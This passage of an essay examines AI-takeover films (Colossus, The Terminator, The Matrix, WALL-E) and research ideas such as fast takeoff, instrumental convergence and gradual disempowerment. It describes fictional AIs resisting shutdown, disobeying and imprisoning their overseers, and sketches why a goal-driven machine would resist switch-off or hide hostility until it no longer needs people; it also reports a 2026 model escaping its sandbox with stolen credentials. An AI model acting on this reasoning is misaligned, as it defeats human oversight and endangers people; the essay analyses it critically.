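People would lose that leverage, much as Butler warned, once Colossus had machines that could build, aim and repair other machines. It would no longer need humans to carry out its orders, so it would no longer need to keep anyone alive to threaten them. Whether people survived would then depend entirely on its goal. Colossus might go on protecting them if it wants to save lives, as its remark about the deaths of millions suggests, but if it wants only to prevent war, it could do that permanently by killing everyone. Skynet, the defence computer in *The Terminator*, tries to exterminate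 people from the start. Colossus doesn't, but it gives them no assurance that they would be safe once it stopped needing them, which makes its order to build on Crete more dangerous than it looks.

### Jones's novel

The film follows the plot of *Colossus* (1966), the first novel by D. F. Jones, who had been a naval commander in the Second World War, according to his publisher, Hachette. In the book, Forbin doubts the wisdom of giving a machine absolute military power, but a President eager to give up the burden dismisses his concerns. The film's Forbin has no such doubts at the start, and its President is a handsome figure in the style of John F. Kennedy. The film thus puts more emphasis on an expert who sees no need for a warning than on a leader who ignores one, as in the novel. According to Sci-Fi Film Fiesta, the book also explores the project's staff more thoroughly.

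The machine in Jones's novel is harsher, destroying Los Angeles to punish the sabotage of the warheads, after which Forbin begs it to kill him. It plans to build its new complex on the Isle of Wight rather than Crete. The novel also ends less firmly, with Forbin's "Never!" followed by a "Never?" that leaves his resistance in doubt. In the 1974 sequel, *The Fall of Colossus*, the machine has banned art and keeps everyone under constant surveillance. Its prediction that people would come to love it has come true for some, and a Sect worships it as a god, while a secret Fellowship tries to destroy it.

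### Reception and later uses

Universal tested the film in New York in May 1970 without publicity, under the title *The Forbin Project*, then withdrew it and re-released it under the longer name. It cost $2 million to make and took about $309,000 in the cinemas that *Variety* tracked. *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007) says the studio made it before *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and held it back because it was too grim. That order is doubtful, because the crew filmed at a Berkeley science museum that opened only in 1968. Critics liked the film more than audiences did. Vincent Canby praised its humour and intelligence in *The New York Times*, and it received a Hugo nomination.

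Writers on AI have used the film to make several arguments. Dodecahedron Books' *The Movie Colossus, the Book Super-intelligence and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compares it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and describes the machines' rise as a fast takeoff. The machines do learn quickly, but they win mainly because Colossus controls the missiles. It had that control before it learned anything from Guardian, and a much less intelligent computer could have made the same threat.

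Sci-fi Interfaces uses the film to illustrate instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would find it useful to acquire the same things, such as resources, better hardware and power over anyone who might stop them. Nobody told Colossus to watch Forbin or build on Crete, but both would help it prevent war, as would almost any other increase in its power.

*Colossus*, from the film podcast The Next Reel, argues that the machine is frightening because it does what its makers asked and never malfunctions. This is only partly right, because the Americans asked for a machine to defend their side, and it ends up detonating warheads on American soil. Colossus still pursues the defence system's original purpose of preventing war, but it is no longer loyal to the country that built it. The President might have been just as unhappy with a machine that followed his instructions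 exactly, but the film doesn't show one.

Recent writers have applied the story to systems already in use. Savino (2023), in *Dark Side of All-Powerful AI Predicted in 1966 Science Fiction Novel*, treats the book as an early warning about today's AI. Hill compares the film's executions with software that helps choose targets for military strikes and deportations and lets the people who act on its suggestions blame the computer. Fierce Network's *Where is your AI off switch now?* places the danger in infrastructure that is too essential to turn off, much as Minsky did in 1970 when Darrach asked him about pulling the plug. Colossus is an imperfect example because it uses force to stay on.

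## The Terminator (1984): a machine that tries to exterminate people

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), as in *Colossus*, the American military hands its nuclear weapons to a computer. This one, Skynet, tries to exterminate people rather than make them obey it, as Colossus does. The film is probably the best-known story of an AI takeover, and researchers often complain about it. It contrasts with stories in which machines guard or farm people, although Skynet does keep a few prisoners alive for a while.

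### Skynet in the first two films

Most of the first film is a chase through Los Angeles in 1984. Skynet has sent a Terminator, a robot covered in living human tissue, back from 2029 to kill a waitress named Sarah Connor before she has the son who will lead the human resistance. Kyle Reese, a resistance soldier, has followed it to protect her. Nearly everything the audience learns about Skynet comes from Reese, who tells Sarah about the war while they hide from the police in a parked car.

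In Cameron's script *Terminator* (1983), Reese describes a new defence computer, "hooked into everything", that the military trusted to run it all. It got smart, saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. The survivors of the nuclear war didn't know who had started it. Patrol machines called Hunter-Killers rounded most of them up and put them in camps for "orderly disposal". The machines kept some prisoners alive to load bodies. Reese was a prisoner too, and he shows Sarah the number that a laser burned into his arm. Shmoop's *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes* shows that the finished film keeps the speech almost word for word.

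The sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), adds dates and an attempted shutdown. *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) gives the film's timeline. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, the military removes human decisions from strategic defence, and the computer learns "at a geometric rate" until it becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet fires missiles at Russia, expecting the Russian counterstrike to kill its enemies in the United States, and three billion people die. Filmsite describes the attack as retaliation for the attempted shutdown.

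Viewers tend to merge the two accounts. *AI might be watching you* (Coyle and Bahr, 2026) summarises both films together and says that Skynet starts the war after people try to "pull the plug", but Reese mentions no such attempt in the first film. The difference matters because Skynet's motive is easier to understand if people were trying to switch it off than if it condemned them unprovoked.

The world had about 5.9 billion people in 1997, so nearly half survive the first day. Skynet's war against the survivors lasts until 2029. Sarah's son, John Connor, teaches prisoners to storm the wire of the camps, and the resistance eventually smashes Skynet's defences and captures its mainframes. "We'd won," Reese tells a police psychologist. Skynet sends the Terminator into the past only because it has lost the war.

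The prisoners who load bodies are the only managed population in Reese's account. Shmoop finds it odd that the machines use people for this when they could build more machines. The reason is probably that Cameron based the camps on the Holocaust, in which the Nazis also tattooed numbers on prisoners and forced some of them to dispose of the dead. His earlier prose treatment, *Terminator* (1982), calls the machines' regime a "cybernetic Reich" and refers to pogroms and genocide. Another possible, but less likely, reason is that Skynet's factories are busy making weapons. The prisoners are even less secure than Butler's domesticated humans, because Skynet needs them only until it runs out of bodies.

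### A fast awakening and a slow war

Skynet becomes self-aware about twenty-five days after going online, which is as quick as any fast takeoff that researchers describe. The "geometric rate" at which it learns means only that its ability grows by the same factor in each period, and that factor could be small or large. After twenty-five days, Skynet's ability would be about eleven times as great if it grew by 10 percent a day, and more than thirty million times as great if it doubled every day.

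Skynet decides humanity's fate in a microsecond, then spends thirty-two years fighting people who are starving in ruins, and loses. This is hard to believe if it keeps learning. Even if its ability grew by only 10 percent a year, it would be about twenty times as capable by 2029. Perhaps the nuclear war destroyed the laboratories and chip factories it needed to improve, but neither film offers that explanation.

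For the plot to work, Skynet has to awaken too quickly for anyone to stop it. If it had taken ten years to become dangerous, there would have been warnings, inquiries and arguments over its budget, and the audience would wonder why nobody acted. A fast awakening also lets Cameron explain the catastrophe in a few lines of dialogue and return to the chase.

He needs the war to be slow for nearly the opposite reason. People must have time to organise, and John Connor must have time to grow up and become a threat to Skynet. People must also be able to win, because a victorious Skynet would have no reason to send a Terminator back in time to Los Angeles, and there would be no film. Treating the war as a forecast is an example of what Nick Bostrom calls good-story bias, the habit of overestimating how likely a future is because it would make a good plot.

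Cameron discarded a final scene for *Terminator 2* in which an elderly Sarah watches children play in a sunny park in 2029 (Cox, 1997). He said he preferred to suggest that the struggle was continuing and might never end.

### Why would it want people dead?

Stephen Hawking made the usual objection to Skynet's motive in a 2015 Reddit Q&A, saying that the real danger from AI was competence rather than malice. His example, which Tegmark also uses in *Life 3.0*, was of people flooding an anthill as a side effect of another project. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016), a report for a think tank called the Sapience Project, makes the same point and says that nearly all serious accounts of superintelligence reject the idea of a robot uprising.

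This objection fits the 1982 treatment better than the films. In the treatment, the computer decides "to have done with the folly that was Man" and to create real order on the planet, which sounds like contempt. In the 1984 film, Skynet sees people as a threat, and in the 1991 sequel they are one, because they are trying to switch it off. Over those nine years, Cameron moved Skynet's motive much closer to one researchers would recognise. Tegmark's conqueror AI, for example, may also kill people because it sees them as a threat.

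The Terminator itself acts without malice. Reese warns Sarah that it can't be reasoned or bargained with, feels no pity, remorse or fear, and will not stop until she is dead. This fits the competent, indifferent machine that Hawking had in mind, except that killing Sarah is its goal rather than a side effect. In the sequel, the resistance reprograms another Terminator of the same model, changing only its goal, and it protects John Connor just as persistently.

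The objection still holds for the war as a whole. Skynet's hostility is at least easy to notice once it launches the missiles. An indifferent AI might take over land, energy and industry without ever treating people as enemies, so people would have no obvious moment to start fighting.

### Are humanoid robots a sensible weapon?

Another complaint is that robots with human bodies are an impractical way to exterminate people, because they are expensive, fall over easily and have to find their victims one at a time. Tegmark argues in *Life 3.0* that a misaligned AI would need only an internet connection, not a body, since it could make money, hire people and manipulate them online.

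Reese gives a good reason for the Terminator's human shape. Its job is to get inside the resistance's shelters, and people easily spotted an earlier model, the 600 series, by its rubber skin. The new ones sweat and have bad breath. For most other work, Skynet uses patrol machines that look nothing like people. The human shape is harder to justify in the sequel's opening, where a metal skeleton crushes a child's skull underfoot on a battlefield in 2029. Nobody there would mistake it for a human, and walking on two legs gives it no advantage.

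A machine trying to kill everyone would also have faster methods than chasing people with guns. In the 1982 treatment, the computer controls chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. Cameron mentions them once, then has the machines hunt survivors through the rubble, which is much more exciting to watch.

Skynet's most serious mistake is attacking too early. Colossus keeps people alive while it still needs them, but Skynet starts a nuclear war less than a month after going online, when people still run the power stations, mines and chip factories that keep any computer working. The story doesn't explain how it then has automated factories that can supply an army. A more careful machine with the same aim would stay useful and obedient until robots could do all that work, and only then attack. Such a machine would be much more dangerous than Skynet, and might take over before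 anybody knew it was attacking.

### Does it have to become self-aware?

In the sequel, Skynet changes from a weapon into an enemy when it becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. one day in August. Neither film explains why self-awareness should change a computer's goals. Eden criticises this sort of plot for having human traits "popping into existence" in a machine, and attributes it to our habit of imagining other minds as versions of our own.

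An AI could be dangerous without any inner experience. It would need a goal that conflicts with what people want, enough ability to pursue it, and some way to represent that people might interfere. A chess program protects its king without being aware of anything, and a more general program could protect its own operation in the same way.

In a real incident in July 2026, reported by Kellman and Bahr, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The date, 22 July, became known as "Skynet Day". Whether or not the model was self-aware, its makers had clearly failed to contain it. People who worry only once a machine becomes self-aware could miss a loss of control that has already begun.

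### Terminator pictures in the news

The nickname caught on because journalists and readers already knew the film. The BBC reported in 2019 that news outlets had for years illustrated articles about AI with the Terminator's metal skull and red eyes. In 2016, Eden had complained that articles showing Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face encouraged a dumbed-down and often mocked picture of the subject.

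Pictures of the Terminator's skull are misleading because they show the weapon rather than the AI. Skynet never appears on screen in the first two films, and a photograph of a data centre would represent it better. A reader who sees the skull above an article on machine learning may conclude that the danger is a walking robot, and that there is nothing to fear as long as real robots walk poorly.

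They can also mislead sceptics. Eden found that critics who meant to attack researchers' arguments often attacked film plots instead, even though most of those researchers had themselves rejected the idea of a robot uprising. A killer robot is much easier to ridicule than a claim about badly specified goals. Researchers have also tried to measure how much films and pictures change public opinion.

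Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has complained that the *Terminator* films don't match how researchers build AI now or are likely to build it in the near future. His complaint shouldn't reassure anyone much, because he has since become one of the most prominent scientists warning that people could lose control of AI. He evidently thinks a takeover is possible even if the films get the technology wrong.

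### What Cameron got right

The attempted shutdown in the second film is closer to researchers' concerns than the robots are. Suppose a machine has an 80 percent chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running. If its operators switch it off, the chance drops to 5 percent, because somebody else might still finish the job. If resistance works one time in ten and failure leaves the machine no worse off, resisting raises its overall chance from 5 percent to 12.5 percent. The calculation doesn't depend on what the goal is, and the machine doesn't need to fear death or hate its operators. Eden notes that some theorists expect self-preservation to emerge this way without anyone programming it.

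But Skynet's reasoning doesn't quite follow this pattern. Its job is to defend the United States, and its attack on Russia gets the United States destroyed. A computer that wanted to defend the country should have let its operators switch it off. Skynet must therefore have ended up with some other goal, such as defeating its enemies or protecting its own network. An article in The Conversation comparing the film with real AI discusses the shutdown and the launch under the heading "Wrong performance goals", which seems right. The operators gave a system with the wrong goal control of nuclear weapons and tried to turn it off only afterwards.

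Cameron has defended his film as a warning, and Coyle and Bahr quote him as saying, "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen." Kellman and Bahr doubt that he meant it as a warning at the time, and repeat the story that the idea came to him in a fever dream. His recent arguments are more specific than the film and don't depend on a machine that hates people. In 2023 he called the weaponisation of AI the biggest danger because it leaves no way to de-escalate, and in 2024 he said that "the Skynet problem" was real.

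GamesRadar's *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"* quotes a 2025 *Rolling Stone* interview in which Cameron said there was still a danger of a "Terminator-style apocalypse" if countries combine AI with weapons, including nuclear weapons. He argued that war now moves so fast that it might take a superintelligence to keep up with the decisions. He has nonetheless joined the board of the AI company Stability AI and is learning to use generative tools in his own work, according to The A.V. Club.

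Military officials have had similar worries. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of the "Terminator conundrum", meaning machines that can make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on rules for them. The usual remedy is to require a person to approve each attack. Cameron's point about speed makes this less reassuring, because an officer with two minutes to judge a computer's recommendation, and no way to check it, will probably approve it.

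## The Matrix (1999): people farmed for energy in a simulated world

Unlike Skynet, the machines in *The Matrix* (1999), written and directed by Lana and Lilly Wachowski, won their war against humans long before the story begins. They keep people as a source of electricity. SF Encyclopedia's *Matrix, The* describes a machine intelligence that farms people "as living batteries", and cross-lists the film under zoos. The captives are more like livestock than zoo animals, but they believe they are living in an ordinary city at the end of the twentieth century.

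### The pods and the dream

Thomas Anderson, a programmer who hacks under the name Neo, has always felt that something is wrong with the world. Morpheus, who leads a small crew of rebels, offers him a red pill that will show him the truth. Neo takes it and wakes up in a pod with cables plugged into his body. His muscles have wasted and his eyes hurt because he has never used them. The year is about 2199, and everything he remembers happened in the Matrix, a simulation he shared with billions of other people in pods.

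Morpheus then explains how this came about, in a speech that Scraps from the Loft's *The Matrix (1999)* transcribes. Early in the twenty-first century people built an AI, "a singular consciousness" that produced a whole race of machines, and the two sides went to war. The machines ran on solar power, so people "scorched the sky" to cut it off. The machines turned to human bodies for energy instead. They now grow people in endless fields and liquefy the dead to feed the living. Morpheus says the purpose of the Matrix is control. It keeps people quiet while the machines take their energy.

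The machines also police the simulation through programs called Agents, which look like men in dark suits and can take over the body of anyone connected to the Matrix. When Neo demands his phone call during an interrogation, the Agents seal his mouth shut. Anyone who dies in the simulation also dies in the pod. The machines grow every new human, so they decide how many there will be, while the people in the pods think they are planning their own families.

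### Who started it

Morpheus admits he doesn't know which side struck first. *The Second Renaissance* (2003), a two-part animated film released in the collection *The Animatrix*, fills in the history. In a 1999 online chat excerpted in *Q&A Reloaded* (2003), the Wachowskis said they had already written the history in some detail and hoped to tell it in an anime series.

The Matrix 101's fan guide to *The Animatrix* recounts the plot. People build robots to do their work and treat them as property. A household robot named B1-66ER learns that its owner means to scrap it for a newer model, and kills him. At its trial it explains that it did not want to die. Governments respond by trying to destroy all robots, along with some of the people who march in their defence. The surviving robots found their own country, Zero One, whose factories are so productive that human economies collapse. Human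 governments impose sanctions and a naval blockade. Zero One sends ambassadors to the United Nations with a plan for peaceful relations, but the United Nations rejects it.

The human countries then bomb Zero One with nuclear weapons, but do the machines little harm. The machines take one country after another. In Operation Dark Storm, aircraft spread a cloud that blocks the sun, but the machines keep fighting. They experiment on captured people and learn that human bodies can supply power. When humanity surrenders, the machines' representative tells the United Nations, "Hand over your flesh and a new world awaits you."

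B1-66ER has the same motive as Skynet in the second *Terminator* film, but it is a butler and controls no missiles, and people could have treated the killing as one crime by one robot. They also had several later chances to settle. Even so, accepting Zero One's offer would not have kept people in charge. Its factories were already taking over the world economy peacefully, and human governments went to war partly because they were losing influence. The history makes the machines' anger easy to understand, but it doesn't justify the pods, whose occupants in Neo's time had no part in the purge. It also doesn't explain why machines that want electricity would try to get it from people.

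### What a human body yields

Morpheus says each person generates more electricity than a 120-volt battery, plus "over 25,000 BTUs" of heat. The first figure isn't much use, because voltage doesn't measure an amount of energy. A BTU (British thermal unit) does, and equals about 1,055 joules. But Wheeler (2017) notes in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?* that power is energy per unit of time, and Morpheus doesn't say how long a body takes to produce 25,000 BTUs.

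A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day and keeps a steady weight gives off almost all of that energy as heat. A kilocalorie is 4,184 joules and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the average output is

2,000 × 4,184 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 97 watts

or about 7,900 BTU a day. Wheeler quotes a range of 6,000 to 10,000, and the website Dedoimedo gives 100 to 120 watts for a person at rest, so the estimate is in the right region. At this rate a body needs a little over three days to produce 25,000 BTU. If Morpheus means 25,000 a day, everyone in the pods must be eating about 6,300 kilocalories, which would suit a cyclist in the Tour de France better than someone lying in a tub.

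The machines also can't use all of this heat. An engine gets work out of heat only as the heat flows from something warm to something cooler, and the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that the two temperatures limit how much it can get. In modern terms, the largest share of the heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − *T*(cold) ÷ *T*(hot)

with both temperatures in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. A body at 37°C is at 310 kelvins and a room at 20°C is at 293, so the limit is 1 − 293/310, or about 5.5 percent. A perfect engine would therefore get about 5 watts from each person, enough to run a small LED bulb. A real one would get less.

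| For one person | Watts |
|---|---|
| Energy in the food | 97 |
| Most work a perfect engine could get from the body heat | 5 |
| Electricity from burning the same food in a power station that is 40 percent efficient | 39 |
| Electricity needed to grow the food under lamps, if 1 percent of it ends up in the food | 9,700 |

With the sun blocked, the air outside might be at −50°C, which would raise the limit to 28 percent, or about 27 watts. But even at absolute zero the machines could not get more than 97 watts, because a body can't keep giving out more energy than it takes in.

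The dead would supply little of the food the living need. Brotherton (2009), an astronomer and novelist, assumes 100 pounds of meat per corpse and points out that people would eat it quickly. At 2,000 kilocalories per kilogram, a corpse would feed one person for about 45 days, and in seventy years that person eats more than five hundred times as much. The rest has to come from crops or something like them, and crops need the sunlight that Dark Storm blocked. If the machines grew crops under lamps, they would use thousands of watts to get back five.

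The machines could feed the humans only if they had another source of energy. Morpheus mentions one, "a form of fusion", in a line Syfy calls almost a throwaway. Brotherton argues that machines with enough fusion power to feed the humans would have more energy if they used the fusion power directly.

The simulation also uses energy. For a pod to produce more energy than it uses, even ignoring food, the machines have to run its occupant's share of a detailed virtual world on less than 5 watts. An unconscious body would give off somewhat less heat but need no virtual world. Wheeler suggests using cows, which eat only plants and don't rebel. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses the pods as an example in arguing that people are rarely the best means to an AI's ends.

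### Brains instead of batteries

Many fans believe that in the Wachowskis' original version the machines used human brains as computer processors, and that an executive had this changed because audiences wouldn't follow it. Wheeler calls this a persistent rumour. The best evidence for it is indirect. Neil Gaiman wrote the short story "Goliath" for the film's official website, and JWE reports in *Neil Gaiman's "Goliath"* that he had read the script first. Gaiman's narrator believes that people in the pods are "central processing units or just cheap memory chips" for a computer the size of the world.

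The fan site Matrix Resolutions' *Matrix Comics* suggests, as a guess, that the Wachowskis may have meant Morpheus to say something similar. Gaiman could have seen the problem with the batteries and fixed it himself. The screenwriter August later proposed the same fix as his own idea, so people can evidently think of it without seeing an early draft. ASC's *Flashback The Matrix* reports that the script sat unmade for years because many people in Hollywood found it too complicated, which makes the rumour plausible but doesn't confirm it.

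Using people as processors would at least explain the simulation. A sedated body gives off heat about as well as a dreaming one, but machines computing with brains would have a reason to keep them active. In "Goliath", people dream with the small part of their brains that the machines aren't using. But machines able to run their own programs on living brains could probably build faster hardware that doesn't need feeding.

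Wheeler bases a different explanation on a rule in *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003) that the machines delete any program without a purpose. He suggests that after the war this rule would have condemned every surviving human, and that the power plants, however inefficient, gave them all a purpose. In his account, this satisfied both the machines that feared people and wanted them securely imprisoned and those that didn't want to commit genocide. He concedes that the Wachowskis may not have intended this. It still explains the pods better than electricity does, and it may explain why the machines first tried to make their prisoners happy, although happy prisoners might simply have been easier to keep.

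A scene in *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003) also counts against the electricity explanation. The Architect, the program that designed the Matrix, threatens to let all of humanity die. Neo replies that the machines need people to survive, and the Architect answers that there are "levels of survival" they are prepared to accept. TV Tropes' *YMMV / The Matrix Reloaded* complains that this contradicts the first film. The machines' willingness to do without people also removes most of the captives' bargaining power, whereas Colossus would have been in real difficulty without its workers.

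### The paradise that failed

While interrogating Morpheus, Agent Smith tells him that the machines designed the first Matrix as a perfect world in which nobody suffered. He calls it "a disaster" because people would not accept it and "entire crops were lost". Some machines thought they lacked the programming language to describe a perfect world. Smith believes that people define reality through misery and kept trying to wake up from a world that had none. So the machines rebuilt the Matrix to simulate the late twentieth century, which he calls the peak of human civilisation.

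In *Reloaded*, the Architect gives Neo another explanation, according to The Matrix 101. After the paradise failed, he tried a much harsher world, full of violence and death, and that failed too. Another program, created to study the human mind, then discovered that people needed a choice. When given one, even if they were barely aware of it, over 99 percent accepted the simulation.

Zookeepers have a milder version of the same problem. A bear with regular meals and a clean, warm enclosure may pace the same few metres for hours, and other captive animals pull out their feathers or fail to breed. Zoos try to prevent this with enrichment, which makes an animal's life less convenient but usually improves it. Keepers hide food, freeze it in blocks of ice or put it in containers that take some skill to open. They may also let an animal choose whether to be indoors or out.

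Much of the Matrix works as enrichment in this sense. Before he learns the truth, Neo has a boss who threatens to fire him for coming in late, which gives him something to struggle against even though the company doesn't exist. Tegmark's zookeeper AI also gives its humans enough variety to keep them interesting, but the machines in *The Matrix* go further because their captives die without it.

The comparison with zoo enrichment fits the Architect's account better than Smith's. Enrichment gives an animal something to do and some control over it, which doesn't require hurting the animal. If people needed misery, as Smith thinks, the second Matrix should have succeeded. The machines still kept a great deal of misery in the third, since a copy of the 1990s includes its wars and cancers. A decent zookeeper would consider whether the animals were better off with these, whereas the machines judge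 the simulation by how many people survive in it.

The choice is a poor one because people make it without knowing that they are in a simulation or what the alternative is. The alternative is Zion, an underground city where those who reject the Matrix can gather and fight. If half a percent of a billion people refuse, that is five million rebels. The machines need somewhere to put them, and Zion is in effect a second enclosure. According to the Architect, the machines have let Zion grow and then destroyed it five times. After each destruction, a chosen rebel picks 23 people from the Matrix to found the city again, and the new settlers never learn that there was an old one.

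### Cypher goes back for the steak

Cypher, one of Morpheus's crew, regrets taking the red pill. After nine years of cold, fear and the same protein paste at every meal, he has dinner with Smith in a restaurant in the Matrix. He knows his steak doesn't exist and the Matrix is making it seem juicy and delicious. "Ignorance is bliss," he says. He offers to betray Morpheus if the machines will put him back in a pod, make him rich and important ("like an actor"), and erase all his memories of the real world.

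Cypher then kills several of the crew by unplugging them while their minds are in the Matrix. The murders aren't a reason to dismiss his opinion of the Matrix, since he could have held it without killing anyone. When Trinity, another rebel, tells him that Morpheus set them free, he answers that he only does what Morpheus tells him to do. He prefers the Matrix to that. *Taking the Red Pill* (Yeffeth, 2003), a collection of essays on the film, includes one under the heading "Was Cypher Right?"

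Cypher's one good complaint is that Morpheus tricked him. When Morpheus offers Neo the choice between two pills, he promises only the truth and warns that there is no turning back. He doesn't mention the ruined planet, the food or the killing machines. Neo therefore agrees to something he can't assess, and presumably Cypher did too. Morpheus partly admits the problem when he later apologises to Neo for breaking the rebels' rule against freeing people past a certain age. The rule exists because the mind has trouble letting go.

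Cypher's second choice is much better informed than his first, because he has lived in both worlds and decides before the machines alter his memory. His preference is therefore better evidence than the contentment of the humanoids' patients, who praise their keepers only after brain surgery. But it is one man's preference, and nobody asked the billions of other people.

Cypher's wish to forget is harder to interpret. He may think the knowledge would spoil the steak, in which case the truth matters to him more than he lets on. Or he may just want to forget nine bad years and the friends he has sold. Either way, forgetting makes the bargain foolish. Smith promises him whatever he wants, but with no memory of the deal, he wouldn't know if the machines broke it and made him a dishwasher instead.

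*The Animatrix* includes another such offer in "Program". A rebel named Cis is fighting a training duel when her partner urges her to return to the Matrix with him. She refuses and kills him, then learns that he was a simulation and that her own side was testing her. The rebels seem to expect that many people would be tempted.

Gaiman's hero makes a more sympathetic request. The machines have bred him to fly a ship against attacking aliens. He destroys the enemy, then learns that the machines saw no reason to spend resources on bringing him home. With his air running out, he asks to spend his last hour in the simulation, where that hour gives him years with the woman he loves. He seems to have nothing to gain by staying in the real world. He feels grateful to the machines, but they may have designed him to feel that way.

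### A captivity nobody notices

Suppose a woman lives seventy good years in the Matrix and dies without ever learning about the pod. It isn't obvious what she has lost. Her life felt just as it would have in a real 1999, and outside there was only a dark, ruined planet. Much of the Matrix is real, though Trinity tells Cypher it isn't. The simulation is shared, so the woman's friends were real people who liked her. Her conversations and work did take place, though in a computer. She was wrong about the year, where her body was, and who was in charge.

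The last of these mistakes is the most serious. "Entire crops were lost" means that the machines killed a very large number of people by designing the simulation badly, then tried another design on the next crop. The victims couldn't complain or leave because they didn't know anyone was keeping them. The woman could also be killed on any day of her seventy years. For example, an Agent might take over her body to chase a rebel, who might then shoot it. Even if this never happens and she feels no harm, she has lived at the mercy of keepers who had no duty to her and whom she never had a chance to resist.

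People in the real 1999 also faced risks they knew nothing about, such as hidden diseases and other countries' missiles, and most had little influence over either. But they could study a disease once somebody noticed it, and some could vote out a government that was careless with missiles. In the Matrix, the machines prevent this kind of correction by using Agents to hunt anyone who finds out enough to try.

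Waking everyone might not be kind. Morpheus thinks most people in the Matrix are not ready, and that many depend on it so much that they would fight to protect it. There would also be nowhere to put billions of people who have never used their muscles. At the end of *Revolutions*, the machines make peace with Zion and agree to free anyone who wants to leave. That would let someone like Neo go and someone like Cypher stay, but people in the pods can't make that choice until somebody tells them where they are.

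## WALL-E (2008): people kept comfortable who no longer decide anything

In *WALL-E* (2008), an animated film that Andrew Stanton directed for Pixar, the passengers of the spaceship *Axiom* live in comfort while robots do everything for them, including steering the ship. They were never conquered; their ancestors bought tickets for a cruise seven centuries earlier. Unlike the people in *The Matrix*, the passengers know where they are, though few of them pay attention to their surroundings.

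The 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" describes a similar danger, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without a coup. The paper is less hopeful than the film about how well such a society would treat people it no longer needs.

### Life on the Axiom

In 2805 the Earth is covered in rubbish, which a small robot called WALL-E has spent centuries pressing into cubes. He finds a living seedling, and a probe robot called EVE takes it to the *Axiom* as evidence that people could live on Earth again. WALL-E follows her.

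The passengers spend their days in hovering chairs that follow lines on the floor, and their lunch comes in a cup. A screen hangs a few inches from each face, and the headrests block the view to either side. Two men discuss over video what to do that day without noticing that they are floating next to each other. When the ship's computer recommends blue as the new red, passengers press a button and their clothes change colour.

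A passenger named John falls out of his chair and can't get up. Robots redirect traffic around him and tell him to stay where he is. Another passenger, Mary, looks around properly for the first time when WALL-E accidentally breaks her chair, and discovers the ship has a swimming pool. In the nursery, a robot teaches toddlers that B is for Buy n Large, the company that built the ship and "your very best friend".

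The passengers have large, soft bodies and can barely stand. The Vermont newspaper Seven Days points out in its review that the first people aboard had ordinary figures, so the change took centuries. A row of portraits in the captain's cabin shows each captain rounder than the last, with the autopilot in the background of every picture.

The present captain has almost nothing to do. On his daily inspection he asks the computer for a series of readings, including the reactor temperature, the number of passengers and the buffet, and each one is unchanged. The film doesn't explain who keeps the number of passengers steady, but the passengers don't seem to plan it themselves. One day the captain oversleeps until half past twelve and turns the artificial sun back to morning so that he can still make the morning announcements, which he calls the one thing he gets to do. He tells the passengers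 that their cruise, which was meant to last five years, has reached its 700th anniversary.

### How the autopilot got its power

Buy n Large ran most of the Earth's shops, banks and transport before anyone left. When the rubbish became unbearable, the company offered people a holiday in space while its robots cleaned up. The cleanup failed, and in 2110 the chief executive secretly ordered the ships' autopilots to take control and never return to Earth, because he believed the planet had become too poisonous to save.

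The order was defensible at the time, but he gave it no end date or condition for lifting it. The *Axiom* kept sending probes to look for plants every year, while its autopilot, AUTO, had orders to ignore whatever they found. When EVE brings back the seedling, AUTO has another robot steal it and put it in an escape pod set to explode. The captain, who had been nervous about going home, is privately relieved when the plant seems not to exist.

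The captain changes his mind after he asks the computer about a clump of dirt that WALL-E left on his hand. The answer leads him to look up the sea, farms and dancing, and by the time EVE recovers the plant he wants to go back. AUTO refuses, arguing that people will survive on the ship. The captain replies, "I don't want to survive. I want to live," and AUTO shuts him in his cabin.

AUTO uses force only at this point, but it has held power over the ship for almost seven hundred years. The captain learns this when he gives the first order that AUTO has a reason to disobey. Without such an order, no captain could have known whether he still had any authority.

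The captain can switch AUTO off, unlike the people in *Colossus*, who have no off switch. He struggles to his feet, reaches the manual override and uses it. His predecessors could have done the same, but they were comfortable and had no reason to look for the override.

In Stanton's early drafts, WALL-E led the ship's robots in a revolt against cruel, boneless green creatures, which turned out at the end to be the descendants of humans. Stanton dropped the revolt and the cruelty, leaving friendly people who have let somebody else run everything.

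### What Stanton meant, and the criticism of the bodies

Stanton told WORLD, a Christian news magazine, that he began by imagining people who were given food and health care and had only a "perpetual vacation" to fill their time. He thought such convenience would make their relationships indirect. He denied that he was commenting on obesity and said he wanted the passengers to be big babies "because there was no reason for them to grow up anymore".

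Andrew Stanton said in Movie Mom's *Director Andrew Stanton on 'Wall-E'* that he changed the film's humans from blobs of jelly to babies about a year and a half into the work. He liked that a baby can become a toddler, which let him show humanity starting again. According to CinemaBlend's *WALL-E's Andrew Stanton*, the idea for the blobs came from an adviser to NASA, who told him that astronauts on a long voyage could lose their bones through disuse and that some people worried a traveller would end up as "a big blob".

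Whatever he intended, audiences saw fat people who can't walk, can hardly read and drink cupcakes from a cup. In Slate's *Fat-E*, Daniel Engber accused the film of using fat bodies to represent a greedy society, a symbol he said works only if viewers already believe that fat people are lazy, weak-willed and stupid. He argued that genes explain as much as 80 percent of the variation in human body weight, and he worried about how fat viewers would feel when the film ended. The A.V. Club's *Your guide to the WALL-E controversy* quotes fat-acceptance writers who make the same objection, including one who says that fat people as a group don't eat more or move less than thin people.

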